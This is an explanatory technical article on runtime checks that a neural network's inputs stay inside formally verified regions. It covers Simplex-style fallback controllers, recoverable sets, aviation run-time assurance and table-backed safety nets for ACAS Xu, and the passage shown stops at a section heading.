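# Runtime checks that inputs stay inside a neural network's verified regions

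## What is a verified region, and why check for it at runtime?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of a robot's distance sensors, and computes another list as output, such as a score for each possible label or steering command. Training sets the adjustable numbers so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers then usually test the network on further examples. These tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, since even a network that takes only two numbers has infinitely many. A network can also fail on an input that looks almost identical to one it handles well.

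Neural network verification uses a proof instead of tests on a sample of inputs. A verifier, a program that reasons about the network's arithmetic, proves that a stated property holds for every input in a set. That set is the verified region, and the proof, or a record of it that another program can check, is the certificate. Verified regions seldom cover every input a network might receive in use, so a system that relies on a certificate must check at runtime whether the current input lies in the region, and it needs a safe fallback for when it does not.

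The property is usually much narrower than "the network is right". As Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define a cat in a photograph mathematically, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. People can, however, write down a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. One of his examples is a property of a much-studied network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. This does not guarantee that the aircraft will do nothing, since another manoeuvre might score lower.

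### A network with two inputs and one box

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron subtracts 3/4 from its input and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3/4),  z₂ = max(0, x₂ − 3/4)

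The property is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. Suppose the inputs are two sensor readings and z₁ + z₂ is a speed command that must not exceed 1/2. The input set is the box in which both readings lie between 0 and 1.

Inside the box, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ − 3/4 is at most 1/4, and therefore z₁ is at most 1/4. The same holds for z₂, so the sum is at most 1/2, which proves the bound for every point in the box. Networks with thousands of neurons require a more mechanical method, so a verifier bounds each neuron from above by a straight line. Here the bound is z ≤ x/4, which holds for x between 0 and 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4 ≤ 1/2. The certificate consists of such inequalities, with exact fractions as coefficients, and a separate checker can confirm them without trusting the verifier that found them.

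If a sensor drifts and the readings become (1.2, 1.0), the neurons output 0.45 and 0.25, and the resulting command of 0.70 breaks the limit. The certificate is still valid because it never covered this point. Readings of (1.2, 0.5) are also outside the box, but they give a command of 0.45, which is within the limit. Outside a verified region, the network may still meet the limit, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

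### The guarantee is conditional

Write C for the verified region, f for the network and P for the property. The certificate establishes

for every x: if x ∈ C, then P holds for f(x).

Verifiers generally prove a property by searching for a counterexample. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) formulates this as checking whether any input satisfies the precondition and also produces a forbidden output. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the set. The problem is NP-complete, so in practice the computation required can grow explosively with the size of the network. According to Corsi and colleagues, current verifiers can handle only relatively small networks.

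The result applies to x(t), the input that arrives at time t, only if x(t) ∈ C. The verifier could not have checked this, because it finished before x(t) existed. The network's output doesn't show it either, because the network computes every command, including 0.70, with the same subtraction and ReLU, whether or not the input is in C. Until membership is established, the certificate supports no conclusion about x(t), however large C is and however good the proof.

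Certifying the network on all the available data does not solve this problem. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that some networks pass certification on their training and validation sets with no guarantee that the certificate carries over to future samples.

Often an engineer chooses the region C, and the verifier checks whether the property holds throughout it. *LEVIS* (2024) instead searches for the largest region over which a property can be proved. Corsi and colleagues divide up the whole input domain. In their system, a small network with two layers of 32 neurons makes the final choice of a robot's action. It receives safety readings (in one task, eleven laser distance measurements) and a short summary vector from a much larger vision-and-language model. Before deployment, a verifier splits the small network's input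 domain into certified and uncertified parts. While the robot runs, actions for certified inputs go straight through, and for the rest a separate safeguard replaces any unsafe action.

Even in a region "proved" to satisfy a property, such systems may violate it, for two reasons. First, the proof may be statistical. The verifier that Corsi and colleagues use guarantees only that, with a chosen probability, at most a small fraction of the certified volume violates the property. Second, a proof normally assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this gap.

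### Robust is not the same as right

Most verification research has concerned a property called local robustness, whose appeal is that it needs no definition of a cat. In the version given in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), a classifier f is locally robust at x with radius ε if

‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x₀)) = class(f(x)) for every x₀,

where class picks the label with the highest score and the double bars measure distance. The comparison is between the network and itself. The true label appears nowhere. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture satisfies the definition at every point with any radius you like, and on a balanced test with ten classes it is right one time in ten.

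Some definitions of robustness also use the true label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, call a classifier robust at a labelled example (x, y) only if no input within the radius receives a label other than y. *When to Trust AI* (2023) likewise starts from a labelled point. This requirement is stronger because the network must also classify x correctly, but it can be checked only when y is known. A new input at runtime has no label, so a robustness proof computed around it then can only show that the network gives nearby inputs the same label as it gives that input.

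Even the stronger definition assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on handwritten digits. They took a network that was certified on 87% of test images, meaning that it provably gives the original's correct label to every image that differs from the original by at most 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit until they resembled other digits, and asked people what they saw. The network agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would still label a "3" as a "3" after the image had been changed into a "5".

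This matters less at a smaller radius. The handmade alterations changed people's answers in 88% of cases at a radius of 0.4 and in 26% at 0.3. A cautious engineer would therefore choose a smaller ball, but there is no general recipe for choosing it, because Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that never puts a wrong-label image closer than a right-label one is as hard as the classification task itself.

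A runtime check that finds an input inside a verified robustness region establishes that the network's answer is stable there. Whether that answer is correct depends on a further assumption about the world. Properties like the speed limit can avoid this problem, because the verifier can prove the same inequality that the engineer wants to hold.

### Four sets that need not coincide

Discussions of whether a network is "inside its limits" tend to run together four different sets of inputs.

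| Set | An input belongs to it if | Can a running system decide this? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified region | a proof of the stated property covers it | Yes, if the region has an explicit description and the system has the exact input |
| Training distribution | it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data | Only by estimate |
| Operational design domain | the operating conditions are ones the designers specified | Yes, for conditions that sensors measure |
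| Model scope | the network's answer is correct | Not in general, without the correct answer to compare |

Aviation took the term operational design domain (ODD) from vehicle engineering. The definition in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers the conditions under which a component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including geography and time of day. In a 2026 policy paper, EASA asks for evidence of safe performance within a system's "declared operational domain", so regulatory assurance, like a certificate, applies only under stated conditions. The term model scope comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as the set of inputs on which a particular network's output is correct. Retraining the network changes its scope,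 even if the task stays the same.

Some of these sets differ for the two-input network. Suppose its training examples all had readings below 0.6. The point (0.9, 0.9) is unlike anything in training, but it is in the box, so the speed limit provably holds there. If the designers count readings up to 1.5 as normal operation, the box covers less than half of the ODD.

The other sets differ on real data. Guérin and colleagues report that an image classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are as familiar as an input can be, yet they are outside the model scope. When they doubled the brightness of test images, taking them well away from the training conditions, the network still classified about 80% of them correctly. They also note that the training distribution has no sharp boundary, so only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in it.

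*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It defines the ODD as a range of positions and attitudes, the cone from which a normal approach comes. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the standard training set, about 64%, lay inside it. Of 2,212 test images, 15.9% were outside the cone but handled correctly, and 15.6% were inside it but handled incorrectly. Those figures imply an error rate of roughly 20% inside the ODD and 22% outside, so in this test, knowing that the aircraft was within its design conditions gave almost no information about whether the network was right. The images were synthetic and the standard for a correct detection was strict, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for other systems.

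The vocabulary is not settled, so readers should check each paper's definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" to mean that the features the network relies on are missing from its internal activity, which is not the same as its answer being wrong. EASA uses "novelty" to mean an input that fits the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description had included some missing parameter.

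### Alarms, and what has to follow them

A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when a condition fails. If the condition is x ∈ C, where C is an explicitly stored region, the monitor is a membership test, which takes four comparisons for the two-input network. A novelty detector instead scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

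A false alarm is an alarm on an input that the network would have handled correctly. The membership test produces one at (1.2, 0.5), and the 15.9% of runway images mentioned above are false alarms for a monitor that rejects everything outside the landing cone. The share of all inputs that are false alarms measures lost availability, because on those inputs the system gives up a service it could have provided. People who build novelty detectors often use "false alarm" to mean an alarm on an in-distribution input, and a detector can have a much lower false alarm rate under one definition than under the other.

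A monitor misses an alarm when the monitored condition fails and it raises none, so whether an alarm was missed also depends on the condition. For example, Tramèr and colleagues placed altered digits inside a certified ball. A membership test correctly raises no alarm for one of these images, because the image is in the region, but the same test has missed an alarm if it is judged as a detector of wrong answers.

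*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding architecture responsible for assuring that a learned component receives only inputs that fit its defined input space and intended function.

For the speed example, the argument starts from the proof that the limit holds in the box. It then needs a check that the current readings are in the box, made on the same numbers that the network receives. If they are not, the alarm must come before the command of 0.70 can do harm. The response must also be safe from wherever the vehicle is at that point. Stopping dead may be fine in a warehouse aisle but dangerous on a motorway. One established design for this, the Simplex architecture, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately. A fault in the check, the alarm or the response can cause an accident even though the proof is correct.

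## How does switching to a fallback controller keep a system safe?

A fallback controller can keep a system safe even when nobody has proved anything about the network it replaces. It has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. Much of the design work therefore goes into finding the last moment when switching would still work.

Suppose a fast sorting program may contain bugs. A short check can confirm that its output is in order and contains the same items as its input. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have verified sorts the list instead. The result is correct however complicated the fast program is. The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) generalized this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, proposing a method of recovery in which simple components control complex ones. Sha also questioned the common belief that diversity in how software is built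 makes it robust. Crenshaw (2008) describes the resulting Simplex architecture as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller, here a neural network, performs well but is unverified. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify but usually performs less well. At every step, a trusted switch selects which controller's command goes to the motors or the brakes.

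A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list. Once the vehicle has acted on a bad command, it is too late to discard it, and the harm may appear only seconds later. The decision to switch to the fallback controller therefore has to account for the command's later effects.

### The recoverable set

Checking that the system is safe at this moment is not enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. They distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set in which a given controller can keep the constraint satisfied for all time. When that controller is the fallback, the smaller set is the recoverable set.

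Write s for the state of the physical system, u for a command, and F(s, u) for the state one time step later. Let b(s) be the command that the fallback gives in state s. A set R is recoverable if

1. no state in R is unsafe, and
2. whenever s is in R, F(s, b(s)) is also in R.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines R as the largest set of states from which the fallback controller b keeps the system safe. In state s, the system applies the network's command u if the next state, F(s, u), is in R, and otherwise applies the fallback command b(s).

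The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in R. Suppose it is in R at step t. If the switch lets the network's command through, the next state is in R because the switch checked that it would be. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is in R by condition 2. The system is therefore in R at every step, and by condition 1 it is never in an unsafe state.

The proof uses the network only as the source of u, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, and engineers can replace the network without redoing the proof. The advanced controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected an imminent ground collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less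 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Real systems also move between checks, which a proof in discrete steps ignores. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA proved a version of the safety rule for continuous motion and checked the proof with a theorem prover. Their rule reduces the system's safety to three claims. First, the system starts in a safe state from which either controller may proceed. Second, between one check and the next, the untrusted controller cannot make the system unsafe or carry it past the point where the fallback could take over. Third, the fallback stays safe from every handover state. The rule treats the untrusted controller as a black box with known limits on quantities such as speed. In their examples of drones following or passing other aircraft, the proofs hold only if the checks come often enough.

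### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car might be heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The network can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds.

A car travelling at v m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. The recoverable set therefore contains every state in which the obstacle is more than v²/10 metres away. At 20 m/s, the boundary is 40 metres from the obstacle.

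Switching at 40 metres would be too late, because the network keeps control until the next check. In the worst case it accelerates for the whole 0.1 seconds:

- The speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
- The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
- Stopping from the new speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres.

The switch must hand over to the fallback controller once the distance falls to 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 metres. Most of the extra distance is travelled between checks, and 0.8 metres of it comes from the higher speed.

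Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 40 metres anyway. If the car is 40.5 metres from the obstacle at one check, the network stays in control. By the next check, the car may be 38.49 metres away and travelling at 20.2 m/s. The fallback then brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at 4.8 m/s. Slower checking requires a larger threshold, which the same calculation puts at about 54 metres for a check every 0.5 seconds.

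The 42.8-metre threshold allows for the worst command the network could give. A switch that checks the actual command can sometimes leave the network in control below that distance. The options Phan and colleagues list for this check include simulating the command for one time step and computing every state reachable within that step. If the network is already braking fully at 41 metres, the next state is recoverable, so the switch doesn't need to override the network.

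This safety argument assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 metres, and a car that switches at 42.8 metres hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

### Two triggers that look alike

The switch in the braking example depends only on the car's speed and distance, not on the network's verified region. The robot system of Corsi and colleagues instead checks whether the network's input is certified. The two designs are easy to confuse because both lead to the same kind of intervention.

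A state trigger switches to the fallback controller when the next step could take the physical system out of the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. This requires a model of the system and a proof about the fallback, but no proof about the network. An input trigger switches when an input is outside the network's verified region. This requires a certificate for the network, and does not by itself establish that the fallback can still keep the system safe.

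The input trigger and the state trigger can each fire without the other. Suppose the car is 100 metres from the obstacle and the network receives an input outside its verified region. The input trigger fires, although the car has ample room to brake. Now suppose the car is 41 metres away, the input is inside the region, and the certificate guarantees that the network never commands an acceleration above 2 m/s². The state trigger fires because this limit on acceleration doesn't guarantee that the car will slow down.

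An input trigger therefore also requires an argument that the fallback controller can recover from every state in which the alarm could first sound. If the input first leaves the region when the car is 35 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the alarm is correct, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. Whether an alarm can come early enough depends partly on the monitor's speed, which a later section covers.

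The state trigger also has limits, because it protects only the property that defines its recoverable set. If that property is avoiding collisions, a network that misreads a speed limit can make the car speed for miles without activating the trigger, as long as the car stays away from obstacles. The trigger also needs a trustworthy measurement of the state. If it gets the distance to an obstacle from the same camera network it is supposed to guard against, every state looks recoverable when the network misses the obstacle. Certified Control addresses this by having the untrusted part supply evidence for a small trusted checker to check.

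The switch can use a network's certificate to decide when to act. Suppose the car can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², but a certificate guarantees that the network will command no more than 2 m/s² for inputs in its verified region. Inside the region, the switch can use the certified limit and wait until 42.8 metres. Outside it, the switch must allow for 4 m/s² and act at 43.6 metres. The difference is less than a metre because only a tenth of a second passes between checks. With longer intervals, it would be larger.

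### Handing control back, and learning from the alarm

In the traditional Simplex design, control does not return to the advanced controller automatically. That is safe, but a single alarm can end the mission. Neural Simplex adds a rule for switching back and a way to retrain the network while the fallback controller is running.

If the network regained control as soon as the alarm cleared, the system would switch back and forth between the two controllers, so the return condition has to be stricter than the absence of an alarm. Phan and colleagues offer two such conditions. The network can regain control if a simulation of its behaviour over some number of steps raises no alarm, or once the system is far enough from the switching boundary.

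The simulated rover uses the distance version. It moves at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a small allowance for blind spots between its sensors, a state at full speed is recoverable if the nearest reading is at least 0.41 metres. The network gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The return distance affects performance but not safety, because the ordinary switching rule still applies afterwards.

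While the fallback controller drives, the network continues to output commands, but the rover does not execute them. A simulator computes where each command would have taken the rover. Any command that would have taken it outside the recoverable set receives a large penalty, and the training algorithm adjusts the network accordingly.

The penalty matters because it gives the network examples of what to avoid. A network gets no such examples if a safety filter replaces its dangerous commands with safe ones during training and it learns only from the safe ones. Phan and colleagues compared the two methods in a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum. After a million training steps, the networks trained with a filter gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

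The rover ran from 10,000 random starting positions, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of them. That gave 70,974 time steps of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone, without the fallback, from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the switching condition | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |
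| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The improvement was not steady. After the first 20,000 updates, there were fewer alarms than before retraining, but more runs timed out. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results show how well the network learned one course.

The other main case study is an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot remove insulin from the body, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if, with the pump off, blood glucose will not fall below the safe range. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network did so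 in none.

Having no failures in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the network will never fail, so the system still needs the switch. Retraining also changes the network's weights, and a certificate applies only to the weights that were verified. A system with an input trigger would have to verify the network again before relying on its old regions, whereas the state trigger works as before.

### Replacing the verified fallback with a stored plan

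Simplex requires a fallback that someone has verified, and for many systems that is the hard part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement. Their system always holds a complete escape plan that it has already checked. Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner extends it into a full plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
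3. A trusted checker predicts what would happen under the plan. If the system would stay safe throughout and forever afterwards, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the planner produces an unsafe plan, or the check takes too long, the system keeps following the plan it already has. The induction is similar to the earlier one, with the plan in place of the recoverable set. The system starts with a safe plan. After it executes the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is still safe from the resulting state, and the system only replaces that plan with another safe one. So the system always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty.

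A checker that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem too. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller's commands take effect at every step if those commands always leave a safe plan available, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

Showing that a system stays safe indefinitely after a plan ends requires an argument specific to that system. In a simulation of robots crossing a circle, a plan ends with the robots moving in straight lines that never cross. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their optimisation short. With seven robots, the planner produced a collision course at step 11, and the robots avoided it by following the stored plan. With twelve, the checker rejected ten proposals. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units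 apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second study simulates groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The planner uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. Black-Box Simplex also interfered less when there was little danger. In a four-aircraft case where both systems were safe, the networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex forced them 1,600 feet apart and so left them closer to their intended paths.

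The checks add computation. For seven robots, they took about two milliseconds on a laptop, even with uncertain positions or disturbances. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the controllers chose a new strategy every two seconds. At that speed, one processor could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A version for real aircraft would need faster code or many processors. If a check ran too long, the safety guarantee would still hold, but the aircraft would follow old plans more often. The checks also require an accurate model of the aircraft.

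### Aviation practice

The main aviation standard for such designs is ASTM F3269, which ASTM International issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. It covers methods for bounding the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain "complex functions", which include neural networks. Its architecture resembles Simplex, with a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aim is for regulators to accept the monitors and the architecture, so that a manufacturer can change the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. Industry is still working towards this. The defence company Shield AI (2025) describes an internal research project to build a compliant system with several monitors for its autonomous flight software.

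Darren Cofer leads a team at Collins Aerospace, which has built two demonstrations on these principles. In the 2020 demonstration, a neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and its estimates guide the steering. The safety requirement is to stay on the pavement without stopping more than necessary. Three monitors estimate the same offset by conventional means:

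- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and serves when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A second component then commands the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team generated the selector and the second component from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

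These three monitors serve a state trigger. A fourth, a novelty detector for the camera images, only helps the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. Its mistakes therefore matter less than they would if it were the only protection.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. This is good evidence that the architecture can keep an aircraft safe when its network has a known kind of defect, but a few staged failures can't show how often the architecture would fail in service.

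The second demonstration used a Boeing collision-avoidance network described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023). The network takes the position and speed of another aircraft and produces a detour of 20 waypoints in under 60 milliseconds. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2% failure rate too high for the network to fly without a safety layer. Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021, and Cofer's team published a flight test with runtime assurance in 2022.

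*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an aircraft safety layer in which the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route when an intruder comes too close. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under both proposals, checks whether the aircraft would stay well clear, and chooses a plan. As in Black-Box Simplex, the monitor checks the backup plan as well as the network's. The scenarios included ordinary encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

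The team also used a verifier to analyse the Boeing network. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But in some cases it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. An input trigger restricted to the verified cases would have excluded such encounters, when a pilot most needs advice. The runtime layer instead checks where each proposed route leads.

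### When there is no safe fallback

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For some systems they cannot. If a car can reliably find the road only by using a neural network, a fallback that steers to the shoulder depends on the component that has just failed. Likewise, a vehicle that loses usable vision needs a fallback that works without vision.

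Some systems have no safe resting state. A fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a ground rover, cannot stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest sending a group of aircraft into circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. This works until fuel runs low. In an artificial pancreas, turning off the pump prevents a further overdose but does nothing about insulin already in the body, so a patient who has had too much needs help from outside the system.

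In some states, no controller can keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states in which some controller, within the physical limits of the machine, could keep the system safe. A better fallback can enlarge the set of recoverable states only up to the edge of this kernel. Osipychev and colleagues found that in most of their network's failures, the two aircraft began so close that a conflict was probably inevitable with any backup planner.

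The remaining option is to restrict operation so that the system does not enter such states. Suppose the car in the braking example has a sensor that detects obstacles at 30 metres. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the fallback cannot stop it in time for an obstacle first detected at that range. At 10 m/s the switching threshold falls to 11.4 metres, so the same brakes and sensor are enough.

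## When can membership in a verified region be decided exactly?

A running system can decide exactly whether an input lies in a verified region if it has an explicit description of the region and the same numbers that the network receives. (A later section covers whether those numbers describe the world accurately.) The test is ordinary arithmetic, and for a single region it nearly always takes little computation. Testing becomes difficult when the verified set consists of many small regions, because their number grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions.

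### Testing one region

A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each number in an input, so checking an input of d numbers takes at most 2d comparisons. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, so checking it takes at most about 300,000 comparisons, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond. Comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding, so the answer is exact.

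A polytope is a region with flat faces, which engineers describe by a list of linear inequalities. Testing m inequalities on d inputs takes up to m × d multiplications. In return, a polytope can fit the safe inputs more closely than a box. The two-input network from the first section keeps its speed command within 1/2 exactly when

x₁ ≤ 5/4,  x₂ ≤ 5/4  and  x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The point (1.2, 0.5), on which the box test raised a false alarm, is inside this polytope because both readings are below 1.25 and their sum is 1.7. The polytope still excludes (1.2, 1.0), where the sum is 2.2. Computing the sums involves rounding, so a careful engineer tightens each inequality by the largest possible rounding error and accepts a few false alarms near the boundary.

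Larger networks seldom have such a simple safe set. A ReLU network follows one linear formula across all inputs that activate the same set of neurons. For each such activation pattern, the inputs that satisfy a linear property form a polytope. The small robot network of Corsi and colleagues has 64 neurons across its two layers, so it could have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. Far fewer occur in practice, but often still too many to list. Engineers therefore tend to use simpler regions, mostly boxes, that cover only part of the safe set.

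For a speed limit, a system could skip the membership test and check that the command is at most 1/2. It needs the test when one output does not show whether the property holds. For example, the property may be that small changes to the input would not change the answer, or that the network agrees with a reference table too large for the machine to store, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

### Searching many regions

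A verifier often proves a property box by box, and the runtime test must find the box that contains the current input. Checking 304,000 boxes one by one, each with bounds on three inputs, could take 1.8 million comparisons, but there are much faster methods.

If the boxes are equal cells of a grid, the system can calculate which cell an input is in. Along each axis, it subtracts the lower limit from the input's value, divides by the cell width and rounds down. The cell numbers form an index into an array, or a key for a hash table that stores only some of the cells. The work is about the same for a thousand cells as for a billion. If the grid lines are unevenly spaced, the system can use binary search along each axis, which takes about 17 comparisons in total for a grid of 32 by 41 by 41.

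A verifier may also create boxes by repeatedly cutting larger ones in two. The cuts then form a search tree, and the system finds the box containing a point by making one comparison at each level. This takes about 19 comparisons in a balanced tree of 304,000 boxes. Trees work less well for overlapping regions, such as balls around training examples, because the search may have to follow several branches. If the network has hundreds of inputs, the search can examine most of the regions.

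Storage is the harder problem. If a grid has k cells along each of d inputs, it has k^d cells in total. The following figures assume ten cells per input and one bit per cell to record whether the proof succeeded:

| Inputs | Cells | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 bytes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 12.5 kilobytes |
| 11 (the robot's laser readings) | 10¹¹ | 12.5 gigabytes |
| 784 (a small image of a digit) | 10⁷⁸⁴ | Impossible |

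Even two cells per pixel would give the digit image about 10²³⁶ cells, and the verifier would have to check every one before deployment. Exact tests that cover a whole input space are therefore practical only for networks with a few inputs.

### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for a grid of possible encounters and stored it in a table. The ACAS Xu table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while recent flight management computers have 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it sometimes gives different advice.

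Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed using the network and keeping only those parts of the table where it might be wrong. They build this "Safety Net" as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, use a verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give for any point inside it.
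3. If the network could give advice that the table does not give at any corner of the box, or if the verifier cannot rule this out, store the box with its table entries.
4. In flight, check whether the current encounter is in a stored box. If it is, use the table entries. Otherwise, use the network.

The verified region consists of all the boxes that the system does not store. Unlike most Simplex fallbacks, the stored table entries are as good as the component they replace, because they give the advice that the original system would have given. The system can therefore switch to them at any moment without losing performance.

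The verification covered 304,000 boxes in two stages. A fast method that computes approximate bounds settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes per design. Slower, more precise verifiers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the rest. For the best designs, the stored table entries took up less than 200 kilobytes.

The proof requires the network to match the table's advice exactly only in the 87% of boxes where that advice is the same throughout. In the other 13%, the corners differ, and the proof accepts any advice that appears at one of them. The boxes also cover only encounters in which the aircraft are already at the same height and fly at 438 and 414 feet per second. Allowing both speeds to vary would raise the number of boxes to 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues chose the fixed speeds because slower aircraft mostly receive similar advice, but the proof does not cover other speeds. A membership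 test that checked only position and heading would wrongly accept encounters at those speeds.

### Checking every grid point

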